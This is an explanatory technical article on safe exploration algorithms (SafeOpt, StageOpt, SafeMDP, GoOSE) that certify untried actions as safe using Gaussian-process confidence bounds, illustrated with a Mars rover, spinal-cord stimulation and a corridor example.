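# Safe exploration that certifies a path to uncertain but promising actions

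## How an untried action can be certified as safe

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning and control theory that studies how systems can learn by acting when some actions do lasting damage. A standard learning algorithm takes some actions that turn out badly early on in order to find better ones later. This is unacceptable when a robot could wreck itself or an untried nerve-stimulation pattern could injure a patient. The system must instead use measurements of other actions to determine whether an untried action is safe before taking it.

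The usual example is a rover on Mars. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simulated one using terrain models of Mars with one-metre resolution. They took its limits from the Mars Science Laboratory, a real rover that can climb slopes of up to 30° and drive 20 metres before it gets new instructions from Earth. The simulated rover starts on fairly flat ground in an area of 120 by 70 metres. One corner has a hill too steep to climb, and another has a crater that the rover could enter but never leave. Suppose the rover has measured only the ground near it, and an interesting rock lies beyond an unmeasured slope. Driving up the slope would show whether it is safe, but could end the mission.

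### The problem

A point x is an action or a state, and its safety q(x) is a number that the system does not know in advance. A point is safe when q(x) ≥ 0. For the rover, x is a one-metre step, and q(x) is the largest permitted climb minus the step's actual climb. Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at a cautious 25°, which permits about 0.47 metres of climb per metre. A step that climbs 0.3 metres then has q = 0.17, and one that climbs 0.6 metres has q = −0.13. In other applications, x is a whole course of action. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, let x be a stimulation pattern for patients with spinal cord injuries and use the threshold to exclude painful patterns.

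The system can measure q at a point by going there, and every measurement contains noise. It must never visit an unsafe point, even to take a measurement. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) points out that many constrained optimisation methods are less strict, since they only have to end with a safe answer and may break the constraint during the search. Nobody can promise perfect safety with noisy data, so the guarantee is a probability. The designer picks a small δ beforehand, and the whole run contains no unsafe point with probability at least 1 − δ.

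Certifying an untried action as safe is impossible without further assumptions, so the methods make two. The first is that the designers already know a small set of safe points, called a seed set, because otherwise the first action might be unsafe. For the rover, a single spot where it can stay put is enough. The second is that q is smooth in some quantified sense, so that similar points have similar safety. If q could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring points, even a hundred readings around a spot would not constrain the value at the spot itself. Sui and colleagues describe a medical version, which starts from therapies similar to those already known to be safe, establishes that a few more are safe, and widens the choice from there.

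### From a few measurements to bounds everywhere

The standard tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. It uses a kernel k, a formula for how strongly the values of q at two points are correlated. A common kernel is the squared exponential, k = exp(−s²/2ℓ²) for two points a distance s apart, which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls toward 0 as s grows past the length scale ℓ. Given some measurements, the model produces a mean and a standard deviation (sd) at every point, including unmeasured ones. The mean is the best estimate of q at that point, and the sd measures the model's uncertainty about it.

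Confidence bounds follow directly:

l(x) = mean(x) − b·sd(x)

u(x) = mean(x) + b·sd(x)

The number b is the multiplier. If the bounds hold, q(x) lies between l(x) and u(x), and any point with l(x) ≥ 0 is safe.

A worked case shows how far one reading goes. Take a length scale of 10 metres, a standard deviation of 1 before any data, and a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The rover takes one reading and gets 1.0. For a point whose kernel value with the measured spot is k, the mean is k/1.01 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.01. With b = 3 this gives:

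| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | l | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| 1 m | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| 3 m | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 1.87 |
| 5 m | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.56 | 2.31 |
| 20 m | 0.13 | 0.99 | −2.84 | 3.11 |

One reading certifies the ground out to about 3 metres. At 5 metres the best estimate is well above zero, but the lower bound is below zero, so the rover may not go there yet. The result depends heavily on b. With b = 10, the lower bound is just below zero even at the spot the rover has measured, so a single reading is not enough to certify any ground.

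### How large the multiplier has to be

Setting b = 2 does not guarantee safety, even though a Gaussian variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean only 2.3% of the time. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The 2.3% applies to one point at one moment, whereas an exploring system relies on its bounds at every point it considers and after every update. If it relied on a hundred independent bounds of this kind, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 90%. Errors at nearby points are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still above 2.3%. The 2.3% also depends on treating q as random, as the Gaussian process does, while the real terrain is one fixed function and only the sensor noise is random. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, state explicitly that the Gaussian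 process is only an aid to designing the algorithm.

What safety needs is a b for which the bounds hold at all points and all times together, for one fixed q, with probability at least 1 − δ. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a result of this type, and later papers on goal-directed exploration state it in the form

b = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

B is an upper limit on the size of q, measured by the kernel's norm (called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm in the papers). This norm is large for functions that reach extreme values or change quickly relative to the length scale. With the 10-metre kernel above, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over 5 metres has a norm of at least 4.1, and one that does so within 1 metre has a norm of at least 20. Setting B = 2 therefore assumes that q takes at least about 12 metres to fall from +1 to −1 anywhere on the terrain.

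σ describes the noise. Roughly, errors in the measurements are no more spread out than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

γ is the most that a given number of measurements can reveal about q, placed as informatively as possible. Formally it is the largest mutual information between the values of q and that many noisy readings. It grows with the number of measurements, but for common kernels it grows more slowly than the number itself, because later readings partly repeat earlier ones. It depends on the kernel and the noise and not on what the readings turn out to be, and a designer can approximate it numerically for any given kernel, according to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016).

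δ is the allowed probability of failure over the whole run.

With B = 2, σ = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives b ≈ 15. Cutting the allowed probability of failure tenfold, to δ = 0.001, raises b only to 16.4, because δ sits inside a logarithm and a square root. Raising B by 1 raises b by 1. B is also the hardest quantity to know, though *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that estimates it from data and still comes with a safety proof.

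The constant 4 is larger than necessary. Chowdhury and Gopalan's own theorem has √2 in its place, which lowers b in the same example to 6.6. Both versions are a large improvement on the bound that Sui and colleagues used in 2015, where b is the square root of 2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ) and t is the number of measurements. With the same γ and δ, that b is about 700 at the tenth measurement. No reasonable number of measurements would certify much with a multiplier that large, so implementations usually fix b at 2 or some other constant, which gives up the theoretical guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) criticizes this practice.

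The formula has a condition that is easy to miss. Fiedler and colleagues state that Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem assumes a noise variance of at least 1 inside the Gaussian process, whatever the noise of the real sensor. Turchetta and colleagues (2019) and Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, set this variance to σ². For a quiet sensor, with σ well below 1, the factor σ then makes the multiplier b smaller than the theorem supports. Fiedler and colleagues give a version that covers this case, derived from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. It divides the noise term by the standard deviation entered in the model, so that σ cancels and a quiet sensor no longer shrinks b. It also replaces γ with a quantity computed from the points the system has measured, which makes it practical.

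Because valid bounds hold at all times at once, the system can keep the highest lower bound l and the lowest upper bound u found so far at each point. The bounds therefore never loosen, and a point certified as safe stays certified.

### The Lipschitz step

A second way to certify a point as safe needs no statistics beyond a lower bound on q at another point. Suppose q changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L is a Lipschitz constant of q. If the lower bound at a point z is l(z), then q is at least l(z) − L·d at any point a distance d from z, and every point where l(z) − L·d is zero or more is safe.

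Suppose the lower bound at the rover's position is 0.9 and L is 0.5 per metre. Since q falls by at most 0.5 per metre, it cannot reach zero before 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 metres. Every point within 1.8 metres is therefore certified, even if the rover has never visited it.

The two routes overlap, since a limit on the kernel norm also limits how fast q can change. In their 2019 paper, Turchetta and colleagues measure distance with a formula built from the kernel, and in that distance B itself is the Lipschitz constant. Prajapat and colleagues use ordinary distance. They first certify the points where l(x) ≥ 0, and can then use L, if it is known, to enlarge that set. In practice L is hard to estimate for an unknown function, and in their 2019 experiments Turchetta and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz step and certified points from the confidence bounds alone.

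### What is safe, what might be, and when to stop measuring

The certified set contains the points that are safe with high probability according to the lower bound l. It starts as the seed set and grows as measurements raise l. In the version with a Lipschitz constant L, a point x joins the set when some certified point z satisfies l(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.

The optimistic set uses the upper bound u instead. It contains the points that could still turn out to be safe if q is as high as the data permit, with a small deduction ε. A point x belongs to it when u(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some suitable z. In the rover example, if the upper bound at the rover's position is 1.6 and ε is 0.1, the optimistic set extends (1.6 − 0.1)/0.5 = 3 metres from the rover, while the certified set extends 1.8 metres. Another reading at the rover's position could matter for the ground between those two distances.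 If it lowers u to 1.2, the optimistic set extends only 2.2 metres from this position, and points farther out drop out unless another certified point supports them.

The system needs an accuracy ε because noisy readings never determine q exactly. It stops measuring at a point once the gap between u and l there is below ε. A smaller ε lets it certify points closer to the true limit of safety, but the bound that Prajapat and colleagues prove on the number of measurements grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

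A point can therefore be ruled out even though it is safe. It leaves the optimistic set when no amount of measuring from the seed set, at accuracy ε, could certify it. For example, a flat plateau behind a band of steep ground may be an excellent place for a rover, but this kind of method cannot establish that if every chain of certified steps stops at the band. For this reason, Sui and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best point that an algorithm could certify from the seed set at accuracy ε, rather than the best point overall.

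### A way in and a way back

So far, each point has counted as safe or unsafe by itself. That is enough when the system can pick any point next, as a doctor can when choosing a therapy. But a rover has to drive to the place it will measure and then drive on from there.

The rover's rule always counts a downhill step as safe, because q falls only when the rover climbs. A step that drops 2 metres has q = 2.47, but the same step in reverse has q = −1.53. A rover that checked each step separately would drive into the crater with a valid certificate for every move, and then have no safe move out. Turchetta and colleagues tested this case in their 2016 experiment with a version that respected the slope limit but did not check for a way back. It soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target.

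Their remedy is to keep only the certified points that meet two further requirements. The system must be able to reach the point through certified points, and it must then be able to return, also through certified points only, to a set already known to be safe, which is called returnability. Checking either requirement depends on the system knowing where each move leads. In the rover simulation it does, and the only unknown is whether the move is safe.

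A graph of five states is enough to show how the filter works. The rover starts at A, and a state passes the first test if its lower bound is at least zero.

| State | l | Moves from here lead to | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | B | Yes, this is the seed set |
| B | 0.5 | A, C | Yes |
| C | 0.3 | D | No, the only way out leads to D |
| D | −0.2 | A, E | No, not certified |
| E | 0.4 | B | No, the only way in leads through D |

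C is safe in itself, but it is off limits because a rover that entered it would have to go on to D, which might be unsafe. E is also off limits because the rover has no safe way to reach it, though it could return safely from there to B. If further measurements at A and B raise the lower bound at D above zero, C, D and E all become available at once, because the loop through C and D back to A is then certified.

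For a machine with momentum, the same requirement applies to whole trajectories instead of single moves. Prajapat and colleagues require that the system can travel from a safe set to the measuring point and on to a safe set within a fixed time, staying in the region certified as safe throughout. They also show that this can fail for a pendulum that can only turn counter-clockwise and has an obstacle ahead of it. The obstacle can only be detected from close by, and by then the pendulum cannot turn back. No choice of measurements solves this problem, and their guarantee of full exploration excludes such systems by assumption.

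### Which point to measure next

Any point that passes the filter is safe to measure as long as the bounds hold. The order in which a system measures these points affects how many measurements it takes before it can act, but not the safety guarantee. Methods differ in how they choose that order. Boundary-driven methods measure along the edge of the certified set to expand it in every direction. Goal-directed methods start with a target, such as the rock beyond the slope, and measure a certified point only if the result could help certify that target or rule it out. The target may come from an ordinary planner that does not account for safety.

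## Exploring the edge of the safe set in every direction: SafeOpt, StageOpt and SafeMDP

Boundary-driven exploration continues until no further measurement could enlarge the certified set, because stopping earlier could miss a better action. SafeOpt (2015) explores this way when a system can try actions in any order. SafeMDP (2016) extends the method to machines that must travel between measurements. StageOpt (2018) learns which actions are safe before it learns which are useful.

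### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt for problems in which one unknown function measures both safety and reward. In spinal cord therapy, for example, the aim is to maximise the muscle response to a stimulation pattern while keeping it above a threshold.

Before each measurement, SafeOpt updates the bounds l and u and extends the certified set with the Lipschitz step. It then finds the expanders. A certified point x is an expander if some uncertified point x′ satisfies

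u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

An expander is a certified point x for which some uncertified point x′ would be certified if q(x) equalled its upper bound. SafeOpt also finds the possible maximisers, which are the certified points whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. If the bounds hold, all other certified points are worse than the best one. SafeOpt then measures the expander or possible maximiser with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

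In this example round, the points lie one metre apart on a line, with L = 0.5 per metre. The points from 0 to 4 metres are certified and those from 5 metres on are not.

| Position | l | u | Gap | Expander? | Possible maximiser? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | No | No |
| 1 m | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 2 m | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 3 m | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
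| 4 m | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | No |

SafeOpt measures at 4 metres. If the readings raise l to 0.5, the point at 5 metres joins the certified set. If they bring u below 0.5, the point at 4 metres stops being an expander and SafeOpt measures at 3 metres next.

The point at 4 metres cannot be the best, because its upper bound of 0.9 is below the 1.2 already guaranteed at 1 metre. It is worth measuring only because something better may lie beyond it. Sui and colleagues tested what happens without this step by comparing SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB, a simpler rule that always measures the certified point with the highest upper bound. SAFE-UCB certifies points in the same way as SafeOpt but does not look for expanders.

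One experiment compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB on 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid. For each function, both rules took 100 measurements from each of 100 random safe starting points. On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the best safely reachable value. SAFE-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it ignored low-reward points at the edge of the safe set that led to regions with higher reward. Both rules very rarely measured an unsafe point. The functions came from the same kind of model that the algorithms assumed, so the experiment tested SafeOpt under ideal conditions.

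A second test used film ratings and counted a film as safe if the user had rated it at or above the mean of all ratings in the data. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the mean. The fourth suggestion from a standard algorithm with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the mean.

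With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never measures an unsafe point and, after a bounded number of measurements, can identify a point whose value is within ε of the best that any algorithm could certify from the seed set at accuracy ε.

### StageOpt

SafeOpt chooses between expanding the safe set and optimising by comparing uncertainties, which makes sense when safety and reward are the same quantity. It makes less sense when, for example, one is a temperature and the other a gripping force, because there is no natural way to compare an uncertainty of two degrees with one of five newtons.

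*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by doing the two jobs in turn. In the first stage, it measures only expanders, again choosing the most uncertain, until all their gaps are below ε. In the second stage, it runs an ordinary optimiser inside the certified set. The standard optimiser measures the point with the highest upper bound on utility. There can be several safety functions, and a point must pass all of them.

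The split also lets the two stages use different kinds of measurement. A clinic can first ask a patient only whether each stimulation is comfortable, and start measuring benefit later. The second stage can also replace numerical scores with preferences, where the patient says which of two stimulations was better.

StageOpt has one theorem for each stage. The first guarantees safety and complete expansion to accuracy ε within a bounded number of measurements. The second guarantees that the optimiser then comes within a chosen tolerance of the best utility in the certified set.

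In simulations with 30 random combinations of safety and utility functions and 10 starting points for each, StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good points sooner. The safety functions varied a tenth as much as the utility functions, which is the kind of mismatch StageOpt was designed for. In a simpler setting with one safety function, the two algorithms performed about equally.

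Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient, in 564 trials over ten weeks, to find stimulation patterns that improved the patient's grip. StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region between the 300th and 400th iterations, and the fitted curve of its results rose clearly above the physicians' best choice after about 400 iterations. The results are encouraging, but they come from one patient, without a control. The model also assumes that the patient responds to a given pattern the same way over time, so if ten weeks of practice improved the patient's grip, some of the late gain may have come from the practice.

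### SafeMDP

SafeMDP, the algorithm in the Mars study by Turchetta and colleagues, keeps SafeOpt's expanders and adds the two requirements described earlier, that the rover can reach each point safely and return from it. It models the world as a graph of states in which each action leads to one known next state. If safety depends on the action as well as the state, as it does for uphill and downhill steps, the algorithm treats each action as an extra state.

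Each round has four steps:

1. Certify states with the Lipschitz step, or directly from the lower bound.
2. Keep those that the rover can reach from the previous safe set in one step and from which it can get back.
3. Pick the expander with the widest gap among them.
4. Drive there by the shortest certified path and take a reading.

The seed set must allow travel between any two of its states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a certified path then exists between any two states the algorithm keeps, so the drive in step 4 is always possible. The algorithm stops when no expander has a gap above ε.

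It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state, and that within a bounded number of measurements the certified set contains every state that any algorithm could certify, reach and return from at accuracy ε. The set contains no state that would fail these tests under perfect measurements.

For the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues modelled the height of the ground as a Gaussian process with a length scale of 14.5 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. They set the standard deviation of the height sensor's noise to 0.075 metres. They ran SafeMDP and several alternatives for 525 measurements each, or until the first unsafe action.

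| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe action |
| Most uncertain safe step, whether or not it is an expander | Safe, but covered only a small part of that area |
| Slope limit, but no check for a way back | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Check for a way back, but no slope limit | Crossed the crater's rim and tried an unsafe action |
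| Random steps | Tried an unsafe action after some exploration |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because that method obeys the same safety rules as SafeMDP. It takes measurements in uncertain parts of the interior, where they could not certify anything new. Measuring at the edge therefore already enlarges the certified set with far fewer measurements than reducing uncertainty everywhere.

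The test does not show how often the theorem's guarantee would hold, because the authors did not use the theorem's multiplier. They fixed β at 2, which by their formula makes the multiplier √2, or about 1.4. They say this aims for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good coverage at this grid resolution, and a rover on unfamiliar ground would have less information to tune them with.

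### Why full expansion is easy to prove complete

All three algorithms rest on the same short argument. Suppose every expander has a gap below ε and the certified set has stopped growing. We then need to check whether the system has missed any point x′ that it should have certified.

If x′ is certifiable at accuracy ε, then by definition some certified point x satisfies q(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. The upper bound u(x) is at least q(x), so x must be an expander. Its gap is then below ε, so its lower bound l(x) is above q(x) − ε. This gives l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0, so the next update certifies x′. The set therefore stops growing only when nothing certifiable is left. SafeMDP's proof follows the same idea but also has to cover reaching and returning.

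This argument does not involve a task. A method that measures only some of the expanders cannot use it unchanged, because a skipped measurement might have been needed to reach something useful. Such a method needs a separate proof that it skips only irrelevant expanders.

The argument also gives a time limit. While the certified set stays the same, each measurement goes to the widest remaining gap, and these gaps must shrink as the data accumulate. Each time the set grows it gains at least one point, so with N safely reachable points there can be at most N rounds of growth. For one safety function this leads to a bound on the number of measurements t of the form

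t ≥ C·(N + 1)·b²·γ/ε², where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²)

This worst-case limit is very loose. With the earlier example's values of σ = 1, γ = 5 and b = 6.6, and with N = 100 and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 25 million measurements. The true bound is higher, because γ grows with the number of measurements. The experiments used between 100 and 564 measurements. The theorem shows that exploration will finish, but the bound doesn't help in planning how long a run should be.

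### When the whole safe set is worth knowing

For some tasks, the goal is to fully expand the safe set. A rover sent to map the terrain it can safely cross needs to explore in every direction, so SafeMDP's guarantee is what its operators want.

Exploring the whole safe set is also sensible when the goals will change. If a clinic expects to optimise grip this month and something else the next, under the same safety limits, it can certify the safe set once and reuse it. StageOpt suits this well because its second stage can be replaced without redoing the first. A goal-directed method would have learned about safety only where the first goal needed it. Exploring the whole set also makes sense when safety is easy to measure and reward is hard to measure.

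Expanding the safe set in every direction also protects against the failure that stopped SAFE-UCB, where the only safe way to a good region led through points that looked poor. A goal-directed method has to avoid the same failure by choosing targets outside the certified set.

It may be possible to explore the whole safe set with less effort. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that SafeMDP's rule gains the most from each reading but can require long drives between readings, because the most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the certified area. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that still explores the safe space but is designed to use fewer actions. It works without advance knowledge of where actions lead, and its safety guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it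 assumes noise-free observations.

### What it costs to measure the whole edge

For a system with one goal, much of the edge may not matter, and the edge grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If a certified set is a block 10 grid points wide in every direction, the edge contains 2 of its 10 points in one dimension, 36 of 100 in two, 5,904 of 10,000 in four, and 737,856 of a million in six. Sui and colleagues used four dimensions to describe electrode placements in data from rats.

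A reading at one of these points also narrows the bounds at its neighbours, so a system does not have to measure every point. But it must narrow the gap at all of them that remain expanders. The computation also grows with the number of dimensions, because SafeOpt looks for expanders by comparing certified points with uncertified ones. A grid with 50 points per axis has 2,500 points in two dimensions and 6.25 million in four.

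Turchetta and colleagues (2019) make the main case against full expansion. They call it a proxy objective because the algorithm tries to learn the safe set instead of pursuing what its user wants. In their example run, StageOpt keeps measuring near the safety limit even though the best point is already known to be safe. The safety function is also the reward here, so the measurements near the limit have the lowest reward. GoOSE, the goal-directed algorithm they propose, takes more of its measurements close to the best point.

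The same paper finds a second inefficiency in SafeMDP, unrelated to its aim. SafeMDP extends its certified set by only one step after each measurement. If the states form a chain and the lower bound at each state is high enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to certify all m states, even though the data already certify them. Repeating the extension until the set stops growing fixes this, and a boundary-driven method could do that too. Comparing SafeMDP with a goal-directed method that includes this fix therefore measures the combined effect of the fix and the goal.

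### Whether edge measurements are also more dangerous

One objection to exploring the edge is that it wastes measurements. A separate objection is that the edge is the riskiest place to measure, because the safety margin is thinnest there.

The second objection fails if the confidence bounds hold, because a point with a lower bound of 0.02 is then as safe to visit as one with a lower bound of 0.69, however many such points the system measures. Edge measurements can still be wasteful.

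If the bounds are somewhat too narrow, the error matters first at the edge. In the earlier example of a single reading, a multiplier of 3 gave a lower bound of 0.02 at 3 metres. Had the correct multiplier been 4, the lower bound there would have been −0.29, and the rover should not have gone. At the place of the reading, the lower bound would still have been a comfortable 0.59. Choosing the expander with the widest gap between its bounds makes this worse, because among expanders with the same upper bound, this rule selects the one with the lowest lower bound. A mapping rover runs this risk even though none of its edge measurements are wasted.

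The evidence that exploring the edge is wasteful is stronger than the evidence that it is dangerous. The example from Turchetta and colleagues shows measurements near the limit, but no violations. In the film test, which used real ratings instead of functions drawn from the assumed model, Sui and colleagues found that SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB both made unsafe suggestions very rarely, and reported no difference between the two. SAFE-UCB uses the same certificates without seeking out the edge, so if edge-seeking added a large risk, the test might have shown it. This is only one dataset, though, and a goal-directed method must also measure at the edge whenever its target lies beyond it.

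The two objections are connected when designers fix the multiplier at a small constant, as in the Mars test. Unlike the theorem's multiplier, such a constant does not cover the whole run, so every unnecessary edge measurement adds another chance of failure.

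## GoOSE: learning only whether the proposed action is safe

GoOSE, short for Goal Oriented Safe Exploration, is an add-on that makes an existing optimiser or planner safe to use on a real system. Turchetta and colleagues introduced it in 2019, three years after SafeMDP. Strong algorithms already existed for many tasks, such as optimising an unknown function, but most ignored safety. Turchetta and colleagues put a check between the algorithm and the system instead of designing a safe replacement for each algorithm. The algorithm, which they call an oracle, proposes an action. If GoOSE has certified the action as safe, the system tries it. If not, GoOSE measures other certified actions until it has certified the proposal or ruled it out.

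The objective f, which the oracle is optimising or learning about, and the safety function q are both unknown. The oracle chooses where to evaluate f, and GoOSE chooses where to measure q. The aim is to solve the oracle's problem with as few measurements of q as possible.

### The main loop

GoOSE maintains the certified set and the optimistic set. At the start, the certified set is the seed set and the optimistic set contains every point. The algorithm then works as follows:

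1. The oracle proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is certified, the system evaluates f there, the oracle receives the result, and the loop returns to step 1.
3. If the target is not certified, GoOSE measures q at one certified point and recomputes both sets.
4. If the target has now left the optimistic set, the oracle has to propose another. Otherwise the loop returns to step 2 with the same target.

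The oracle learns nothing about f from a target that GoOSE drops. It simply has fewer points to choose from next time.

GoOSE builds both the certified set and the optimistic set by extending them repeatedly. A point that has just joined the optimistic set can support the addition of another, so this set can extend far beyond the certified one. Each point in the optimistic set must also pass the tests for a way in and a way back, but these tests use the optimistic set instead of the certified one. A target therefore stays available only while some complete route to it and back could still turn out to be safe.

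The system never tries an uncertified proposal, so safety does not depend on the oracle. At worst, a bad oracle wastes measurements, for example by proposing one remote target after another.

### Choosing what to measure

In step 3, GoOSE chooses what to measure using a procedure that Turchetta and colleagues call safe expansion, which replaces boundary-driven exploration. The procedure first lists the certified points whose gap between u and l is still above ε.

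GoOSE then ranks the points in the optimistic set that the lower bounds have not yet shown to be safe. It ranks them with a priority heuristic h, which is higher for points that matter more for the target. A natural choice for h is the negative length of the shortest path from the point to the target through the optimistic set, so the target ranks first, followed by the points closest to it.

GoOSE would like to settle the highest-ranked point immediately, but no certified point may be near enough to say anything about it. It therefore goes down the ranking until it finds a point z that some listed point x could certify in a single step:

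u(x) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0

This is SafeOpt's test for an expander, except that z must also have the right rank. If several points share that rank, GoOSE considers them together. It then measures the expander with the widest gap.

If h ranks all points equally, every expander qualifies. Turchetta and colleagues note that GoOSE then chooses measurements as SafeMDP does. The priority heuristic is therefore the only difference in how the two algorithms select measurements, although GoOSE also stops measuring once the current target is settled.

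The five-state graph from earlier shows why the ranking leaves out points that are safe in themselves but off limits. State C is one such point, because its only exit leads to the uncertified state D. Suppose the oracle proposes state E, which lies beyond D. The lower bounds for C and E are already above zero, so no more measurements are needed to establish their safety. Only D remains in the ranking, and GoOSE looks for a certified state whose measurement could show whether D is safe.

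### A worked example in a corridor

A rover stands in a corridor of 21 cells, numbered −10 to 10. Cell 0 is the seed set and the oracle proposes cell 5. The rover can move one cell in either direction, so it can always go back the way it came. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has no Gaussian process, and the bounds at unmeasured cells come only from L, which is 0.5 per cell. Measurements are accurate to ±0.1, so with ε = 0.2 one measurement of a cell is enough. Each step counts equally, so a cell's priority depends only on how many steps it is from cell 5.

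The true values include q(0) = 1.0, q(1) = 1.2 and q(3) = 1.1, and each reading happens to match the true value.

| Cell measured | Reading | l | u | Distance certified | Certified cells afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 cells | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 cells | −1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 cells | −1 to 5 |

GoOSE measures cell 0 first because it is the only certified cell. The candidates are then cells −1 and 1, both with a lower bound of 0.4 and an upper bound of 1.6. Certifying cell 5 from cell 1, four cells away, would require q(1) to be at least 2.0, which is above the upper bound. GoOSE therefore moves down one rank to cells 4 and 6, each one step from the target. Certifying cell 4 from cell 1 requires q(1) to be at least 1.5, which is within the bounds, so cell 1 is an expander. Cell −1 is too far away to certify either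 cell, so GoOSE measures cell 1.

The reading at cell 1 certifies cells 2 and 3. Cell 2 now has bounds of 0.6 and 1.8, and cell 3 has bounds of 0.1 and 2.3. A value of at least 1.5 at cell 2 or 1.0 at cell 3 would certify cell 5 directly, and both are possible within these bounds. GoOSE chooses cell 3 because its bounds are further apart. The reading there raises the lower bound at cell 5 to exactly zero, which is enough to certify it, so the rover drives to cell 5 and evaluates the objective. It has crossed cells 2 and 4 without measuring them.

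Cell 5 was only narrowly certified. If the sensor had read 1.05 at cell 3, which is within its accuracy, the certified distance would have been 1.9 cells and cell 5 would have stayed uncertified. GoOSE would then have taken a fourth measurement, at cell 4.

### The same corridor without a target

Now suppose the left side of the corridor mirrors the right, with q(−1) = 1.2 and q(−3) = 1.1, and q is also 1.1 at cells −5, −7 and −9. GoOSE still measures the same cells, 0, 1 and 3.

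A boundary-driven rule that always measures the expander with the widest gap also starts at cell 0. Cells −1 and 1 then tie. If the rule breaks the tie to the left, it measures cell −1, which certifies cells −2 and −3. Cell −3 now has a gap of 2.2, while cell 1 still has a gap of 1.2, so the rule measures cell −3. That reading certifies cell −5, which also has a gap of 2.2. Each reading on the left creates a new edge cell that is more uncertain than cell 1, so the rule follows the corridor to its end before turning back. It measures eight cells (0, −1, −3, −5, −7, −9, 1 and 3) before it certifies cell 5.

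How many measurements GoOSE saves depends on how the tie is broken and on the terrain. If the rule had broken the tie to the right, it would have measured cells 0, 1 and 3, just like GoOSE. If the left side had run to cell −100 with the same pattern of values, breaking the tie to the left would have led to 53 measurements instead of eight, and GoOSE would still have needed three.

### Ruling out a target without visiting it

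Suppose instead that q(3) = 0.2, with everything else on the right as before. GoOSE takes the same first two measurements and again chooses cell 3, which it has already certified with a lower bound of 0.1. The reading of 0.2 gives cell 3 an upper bound of 0.3. Cell 2's q can be at most 0.5 higher than cell 3's, so its upper bound is 0.8.

GoOSE now checks how far each certified cell could extend the optimistic set, which is (u − 0.2)/0.5 cells.

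| Cell | u | Optimistic distance | Distance needed to reach cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 cells | 4 cells |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 cells | 3 cells |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 cells | 2 cells |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 cells | 1 cell |

No certified cell reaches cell 4. Cell 4 therefore leaves the optimistic set, along with every cell beyond it, including the target. The oracle must now propose a cell between −10 and 3. If it proposes one on the left, GoOSE measures there for the first time.

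Cell 5 may still be safe, like the plateau behind steep ground mentioned earlier, because the reading at cell 3 leaves q(5) anywhere between −0.9 and 1.3. Descriptions of GoOSE often blur the difference between an unsafe target and one that the algorithm cannot certify. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) says that GoOSE queries points until it determines whether the proposal is safe or unsafe. A diagram caption in the original 2019 paper also refers to removing "provably unsafe" decisions. That paper's main text is more accurate, and says that GoOSE removes a proposal it cannot guarantee to be safe, given knowledge of the constraint to accuracy ε.

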